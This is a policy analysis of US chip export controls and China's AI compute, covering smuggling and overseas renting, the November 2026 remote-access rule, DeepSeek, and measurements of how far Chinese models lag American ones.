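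An Asia Society essay replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the American controls, and has wasted billions of dollars on it. It adds that SMIC's most advanced chips cost 40% to 50% more to make than TSMC's equivalents, with about a third of the yield. Beijing already wanted its own chip industry before the controls, but Huawei's spending suggests that they sped up the effort.

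So far, the extra investment has not made up for what Huawei lost. Its newest chip is weaker than the one it made partly with TSMC's dies, and the supply of Chinese HBM is enough for less than a fifth of the Ascend chips it is making in 2026. The investment could succeed in the 2030s if China develops EUV machines and learns to fold large chips. A government that expects AGI before 2030 has good reason to accept that risk. One that expects a longer competition has to weigh several years of weaker Chinese chips against the possibility that China will eventually need no foreign equipment.

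## Overseas data centres, smuggling and the rule of November 2026

Chinese AI companies have much more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened, chips smuggled into China, and chips rented in data centres abroad. Lowering a performance threshold does not stop the smuggling or the renting, so the United States has had to extend its controls to more countries and more kinds of transaction, as well as change the threshold.

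### Where Chinese companies get their compute

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or can rent. The total was about 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
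| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Reported cases and simulations |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Makers' reports and Epoch AI's data |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Known projects and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose accounts show much of what they sold to China. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent in computing power to only 224,000 H100s, and 116,000 H800s, each equivalent to one H100. The main uncertainty is how many A100s went to China, which analysts have to guess because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide.

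The smuggling estimate for 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its median was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each unknown and records the resulting totals. The median over 200,000 rounds was 312,000 H100e. It had been 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on what investigators happen to uncover.

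Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. Its 2026 output alone would nearly double this part of the total. The number of chips is fairly well documented, but it is less certain how many H100s each chip is equivalent to and whether the chips reach their advertised speeds.

Rented compute is the largest part and the hardest to estimate. Zakaria started with known projects, chiefly a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The simulation then added ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, and a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. The four largest American cloud companies declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

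The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the low estimates to the sum of the high ones. That would be right if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out and the true range is narrower.

About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100e are inside China. Zakaria compares the total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide. By that estimate, China hosts about 9% of the world's compute, and its companies can use about 14%. If the United States has 72%, as Epoch AI's data indicate, renting lowers the American advantage from about 8:1 to about 5:1.

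Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. These delays seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since most of the traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and a developer in Beijing mainly has to send the training data once. Reuters has also reported that Chinese companies used data centres in Thailand and Malaysia to train models (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

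### Checking the total against demand

In a companion article also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services need and arrived at 2.8 million H100e as well. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished.

Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, video generators, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. If chips that serve users work only 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at a given moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of 2.8 million H100e acquired.

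The agreement between the two articles is weak evidence. The 20% is a guess based on conversations and other people's guesses, and the plausible range of 10% to 30% gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to count idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips idle at a given moment. Dividing only the working chips, roughly 270,000 H100e, by 20% would give about 1.4 million.

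An official Chinese figure is a better check on part of the estimate. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

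### Why each diverted chip matters more over time

Under a fixed threshold, the best chip that China can legally import stays the same, but smugglers and foreign data centres can supply newer ones. In 2020 the best chip they could have supplied was the A100, which counts as 0.3 H100e. By 2025 it was one from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which Zakaria counts as about 2.5 H100e. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 older chips into China in 2024. If those had been B200s, they would have added 350,000 H100e.

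At the long-run rate of improvement, smuggling the same number of chips three years later brings in 4.3 times as much compute. If the threshold stays fixed, the gap between legal and smuggled chips widens, and so does the gain from smuggling. One B200 has the arithmetic performance of about 17 H20s, so a buyer gains far more from a smuggled chip today than when the A800 and H800 were legal.

However, the leader's compute grows as well. The number of smuggled chips would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year to remain the same share of chips sold worldwide, because that number grows at the same rate. If enforcement holds the number of smuggled chips constant, smuggling reduces the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's by less and less. But it still helps the rival reach any given level of compute sooner, because each year's smuggled chips add more compute than the previous year's.

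### Owning chips and renting them

Most renting of chips was legal, unlike smuggling, which was always illegal. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives no controlled hardware or software.

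BIS had stricter rules for buying chips than for renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its foreign subsidiaries. BIS restated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026, amid questions about how Chinese companies with operations in Malaysia had obtained high-end processors (Quartz, 2026). The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to shut down existing services (BIS, 2026). In the summer of 2026, an exporter therefore needed a licence to sell a Chinese company a B300 for a data centre in Malaysia, but the company could usually rent one there from somebody else.

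### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration had tried to deal with overseas data centres in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US attempt to cap compute country by country. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors but let buyers who accepted its security conditions obtain it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence for advanced chips worldwide, and that most obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025. The framework also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

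The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most of the world, including India, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states, was in the middle tier. The White House's fact sheet gave this tier's limits in numbers of advanced chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100.

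| Buyer or arrangement | Limit in the middle tier |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 chips, not counted against the country's limit |
| Each country | 50,000 chips |
| Each country with a security agreement with the United States | 100,000 chips |
| An approved company from a middle-tier country | 320,000 chips over two years |
| An approved company from the United States or a close ally | 7% of the company's total AI compute in any one country |

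BIS set each country's basic limit at 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Each better chip would have used more of this allowance, which equals about 50,000 H100s but only 14,000 B300s. Fifty thousand H100s is about 0.2% of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 alone. A middle-tier country that relied on its basic allowance would have had a rapidly shrinking share of the world's compute.

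The 7% limit would have worked differently, because it was a share of a company's compute. If a large American cloud company multiplied its compute by 2.5 in a year, the amount it could place in Malaysia would grow by the same factor without any action by BIS. The framework combined a fixed limit for most countries with one that would rise with the compute of the American companies most likely to build data centres there. This would have encouraged middle-tier countries to rent from American companies instead of building their own capacity.

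Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and US allies protested, with Nvidia among the strongest opponents. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. BIS argued that the framework burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. During the 18 months it took to replace the framework, according to Reuters, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

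### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule (one that takes effect before the public has commented on it). The rule formally repealed the Diffusion Framework and came into force on 19 November.

Its most important part covers data centres that serve Chinese companies. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China. The requirement applies to overseas data centres in any country. A data centre that begins to serve such customers after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. BIS will consider applications case by case.

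BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, counted across a single data centre or several that operate as one. That is about 760 H100s, 214 B300s (three of Nvidia's standard racks) or 86 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips (little more than one rack). As chips improve, a data centre will be able to use fewer of them for Chinese customers without a licence, but the amount of compute allowed will stay the same.

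This amount is very small compared with frontier training. At 30% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about 130 years to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. But they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, in about five months, based on the chip-hours Corvino cites. As training methods improve, the same compute will produce better models. The threshold can keep any one data centre from giving a Chinese company frontier-scale compute, but it doesn't keep Chinese companies below a fixed level of capability or cap the total compute they can rent.

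The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers diversion more likely in these countries and can add others. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese customer still comes under the data-centre requirement.

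The data-centre requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat. ByteDance and Alibaba rely on them, so the exemption could cover a large amount of compute. It also requires someone to establish what the chips are being used for, which was already hard with exported supercomputers in the 1990s.

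Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This gives the US government some influence over chips that have already left the country, which earlier limits on sales did not. The threat is serious because the world's AI compute is growing so quickly that an operator unable to buy new chips would soon have a much smaller share of the market.

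BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have advanced chips made by foreign factories such as TSMC's.

If the rule ended all the renting that Zakaria estimated, Chinese companies would lose about a million H100e, or 36% of their compute, and the American advantage would return to about eight to one. Some of the renting is exempt or below the threshold, so the actual loss will be smaller, especially if BIS grants many licences. Even losing half of the rented compute, though, would cancel out more than half a year of Huawei's production.

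### Why the rule came in November

Officials had been working on the rule for months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September. A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, explains the rule's timing.

Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US officials had been investigating since 2024 whether it had also illegally passed chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports.

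They also exposed a dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not. Three days later BIS announced the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the White House had forced Commerce to act. If Commerce did not want the rule, it may enforce it weakly, particularly as it will decide the licences case by case.

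On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out. A week before the listing, Megaspeed said that it complied with all applicable laws. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigations are continuing.

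Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act

The November rule controls renting indirectly, through the export and transfer of chips. It does not treat renting as an export, and a data centre inside the United States needs no export licence for its chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. BIS would then no longer have to base its rules on the movement of hardware, though a future administration could choose not to use the authority.

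An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It then went to the Senate, which had its own version, S. 3519. Cloud companies and foreign governments objected to such broad American power over an international service, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

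Enforcing the act would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. These checks could replace some of the guesswork in estimates of China's compute. Zakaria argues that the government needs this information even if it restricts no one's access, because officials cannot otherwise tell whether their controls are working.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, deals with smuggling. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The requirement would apply to new chips, so those already in China would be unaffected. But at the current pace of sales, chips sold after it took effect would make up most of the world's AI compute within about a year. BIS would then know more about where the chips were, but would still need cloud companies'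 records to find out who was using them.

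## DeepSeek and the cost of a compute deficit so far

The United States has five to eight times as much compute as China, depending on whether you count the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, made this widely known in the winter of 2024–25.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported that the final training run took just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. To save compute, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word or part of a word, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits.

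OpenAI released GPT-4o seven months before DeepSeek released V3. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores GPT-4o at 95.5 and V3 at 94.1 on a composite scale where the best result of the period is 100.

In January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that software can check. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. It cost users about a thirtieth as much, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day.

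Opponents of export controls concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped Chinese engineers learn to do more with less computing power. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called them a failure that May. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost one would expect given how quickly training was getting cheaper. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, far more than the final training run used.

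Amodei was right about the cost, but V3 is weak evidence for either side. DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first American rule allowed, so its results can't be used to judge the stricter rule of October 2023. Models from 2026 are a better test of that rule.

### The lag in 2026

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between them is a reasonable estimate of China's lag.

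*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's own index and reports an average lag of four months since January. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers only cybersecurity and reports a longer lag of six to seven months.

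In its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best explained which models solved which tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concentrates on hacking, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on our new* (2026).

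| Source | Chinese model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
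| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

The figures for GLM-5.2 and for UK AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro are the time between the releases of the Chinese model and the American model it matched.

### Why the measures differ

How far V4 Pro trails American models depends heavily on the test. It was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. One of those two, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was much smaller on problems in the style of a well-known math competition, where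 V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers train their models for the tests they know, or because the questions leak into the training data. Many public benchmarks may also have become too easy, since a test can't measure how much better one model is when both score close to 100%.

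The gap is also larger on long tasks than on short ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. A week later, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

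A small difference in reliability can produce a large gap of this kind. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete all 32 steps without an error in about 72% of attempts, compared with about 38% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time.

The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because time had passed. Moonshot had already offered the model as a service in October, when the lag was only one to two months. The lag grows between Chinese releases and shrinks with each new one, so an average is more informative than the figure for any single day.

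These comparisons leave out models that are not publicly available. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic initially gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, and a company can use a model for its own research before giving outsiders access. If private models were counted, the lag could therefore be longer than any figure in the table, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

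A government worried about hacking or automated research should give more weight to the results on private tests and long tasks, which are closer to that kind of work. Most of these results suggest a lag of four to eight months.

The lag of open models behind closed ones shows no clear trend. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the lag in hacking had fallen to between four and seven months, from between six and ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in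 under a year, but Epoch AI's results don't show the lag shrinking.

### How better methods help both sides

Gains in algorithmic efficiency help richer and poorer developers in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency. To show how fast it can grow, they note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

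Rising efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets developers get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect). As a result, poorer developers reach old capabilities while richer ones move on to new ones.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each new model, a rival spends $100 million, and efficiency triples every year. A certain capability costs $1 billion to reach at the start. The last two columns show how much the leader's and the rival's models would have cost to train at the start.

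| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Leader's $1 billion is worth | Rival's $100 million is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | $300 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion | $2.7 billion |

The rival reaches the capability after just over two years. By then the leader can train a model that would originally have cost $10 billion. The rival stays two years behind as long as both budgets remain the same and efficiency keeps tripling.

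Hacking is a recent example of both effects. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated hacking tools from start to finish on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Epoch AI likewise found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, in June.

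The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget would improve accuracy little. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a small advantage can be worth a lot when models compete directly, as they do in financial trading.

### Whether small budgets gain as much as large ones

The example assumes that a new method multiplies both budgets by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that this is often wrong. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution, and could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations from the literature contributed less than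 another factor of 10.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, improves faster with added compute than the design it replaced. Its advantage is modest in small models and very large in big ones. This explained most of the unexplained gain and brought the total they could account for to a factor of about 6,900, most of it from the transformer. Developers of small models had therefore gained much less than the headline figure.

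In the example above, a method that tripled the value of the rival's $100 million but multiplied the value of the leader's $1 billion by six would raise the effective ratio from ten to twenty. A compute deficit could then put the rival further behind even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. But both countries have long used the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many other innovations help about equally at every scale. It is unknown whether the next important innovation will favour large budgets.

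*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by three of the same researchers, argues in the other direction. Each further increase in compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text by less than the one before, so as every budget buys more compute, models trained on small budgets should approach the best ones. The argument is good for text prediction, but small differences in prediction may still matter in long tasks, where errors accumulate.

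### Why the lag is so short

China's lag is shorter than the compute ratio implies. If both developers in the example doubled their spending every year, the rival would be about 15 months behind at a ratio of ten to one, and about 11 months behind at five to one. These results depend on the assumed pace of efficiency gains, but most measurements of China's actual lag are well below both figures.

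Published research is one reason, because a follower can read the leader's papers and skip experiments that failed. Even when the leader publishes little, the follower learns what is possible. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, yet by Raschka's measure, R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out. DeepSeek then published its own method, which others could copy.

A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The weaker model can then learn good solutions the stronger one has already found, without having to discover them by trial and error. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on answers from R1, and it solved 72.6% of problems from an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

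American companies say that Chinese rivals distill American models in breach of their terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). GLM-5.2's developer did not respond to Axios.

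Nobody outside these companies knows how many months distillation saves them. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 words or parts of words, they would equal about half a percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to replace the main stage of training, but it could help a lot in the final stages, where developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so it can bring a follower closer to the models a leader has released but not to those it keeps private.

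Rented chips account for another part of the difference. In the example, a ratio of five to one instead of eight to one shortens the lag by about three months.

There is little sign that China is concentrating its compute on a few projects, although doing so might also make up for its shortage. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. CAISI observed in late 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. American compute is also divided among several companies, and much of it is used to serve customers. The ratio of the two countries' total compute can therefore differ greatly from the ratio of the compute used in their largest training runs.

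A national chip shortage need not prevent one good training run, because a single run can use a small share of a country's chips. DeepSeek-V3's final run used 2,048 chips for two months, when China had hundreds of thousands. A shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments researchers can do beforehand and how many people can use the model afterwards.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese companies needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, he said, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. DeepSeek's V3 model, released a few months later, probably removed much of that disadvantage.

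In December 2025, DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. DeepSeek planned to use more for later models.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much compute. OpenAI could devote much of its compute to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said the gap might be widening.

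Companies that want more chips or government support have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties, but they also have a reason to play them down, because they need to persuade customers and investors that their models are competitive. Lin's account of prioritizing customers over research is particularly believable, because any company without enough chips to meet demand faces that choice.

### Running more copies

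Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on compute efficiency, expected Chinese models to match American ones on many tests when he wrote *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND. But he thought that even if Chinese models caught up completely, the United States would still have an advantage because its larger stock of chips would let it run more models.

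If two countries have equally good models and devote the same share of their compute to running them, the one with eight times the compute can run eight times as many copies. It can instead run the same number of copies and let each work on a problem for eight times as long, which often improves the answer. When AI agents write software, search for security flaws or do research, having more of them means they can attempt more of the work at once.

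Efficient models can offset some of this advantage. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark. Prices reflect profit margins as well as compute, though. Even halving the compute needed for each task would only reduce a fivefold deficit to two and a half to one.

A developer short of chips can also publish its model's weights. Customers can then run the model on their own chips, including Nvidia chips outside China, so the developer can reach users it could not serve itself. DW (2026) links the Chinese preference for open models built on "good enough" technology to American limits on chips. But a developer learns less from users who run its model elsewhere. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models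 directly on user feedback. If so, a shortage of chips for serving customers would eventually make the developer's models worse.

The number of copies matters more for some tasks than for others. A country that wants AI to do the work of millions of employees needs a very large number of chips. An attacker who wants one working browser exploit may need only about $1,000 worth of compute, and eight times as much would make little difference.

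## AI 2027 and how a compute deficit becomes a delay

Most measurements put Chinese AI models four to eight months behind American ones, although the United States has at least five times as much compute. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that offers one explanation of why such a large deficit might cause only a short delay. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses people at every intellectual task by December. China has far fewer chips but stays only two to six months behind.

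### The scenario's compute forecast

The numbers come from a supplement by a co-author of the scenario. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips would account for a factor of 1.35 a year and more chips for a factor of 1.65. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American company, would also raise its share of the total from 5–10% to 15–20%, so its own compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

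This part of the forecast has held up well. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has since estimated about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was then using about 1.74 million H100e, or roughly 9% of the total.

AI 2027 gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in early 2026. That compute is divided among many companies, the best of which is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government then merges the companies' research and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power station. Dean expected China's total share to stay roughly constant and the part devoted to AGI to rise from 2% to 12% of world compute.

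Pooling compute in one project is the main reason the lag stays short. In a later article, AI Futures Project, the organisation that published AI 2027, estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. But the American chips are split among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's compute and OpenAI 5–10%, while China's DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China pooled 10% in one project and the leading American company had 15–20%, the American company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project. The article estimates that the resulting lag would be three to six months through 2028.

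By August 2027 in the scenario, American companies have 70% of the world's compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. China is two months behind, but that gap reflects espionage as well as compute, because Chinese spies stole the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February. Without further thefts, China progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

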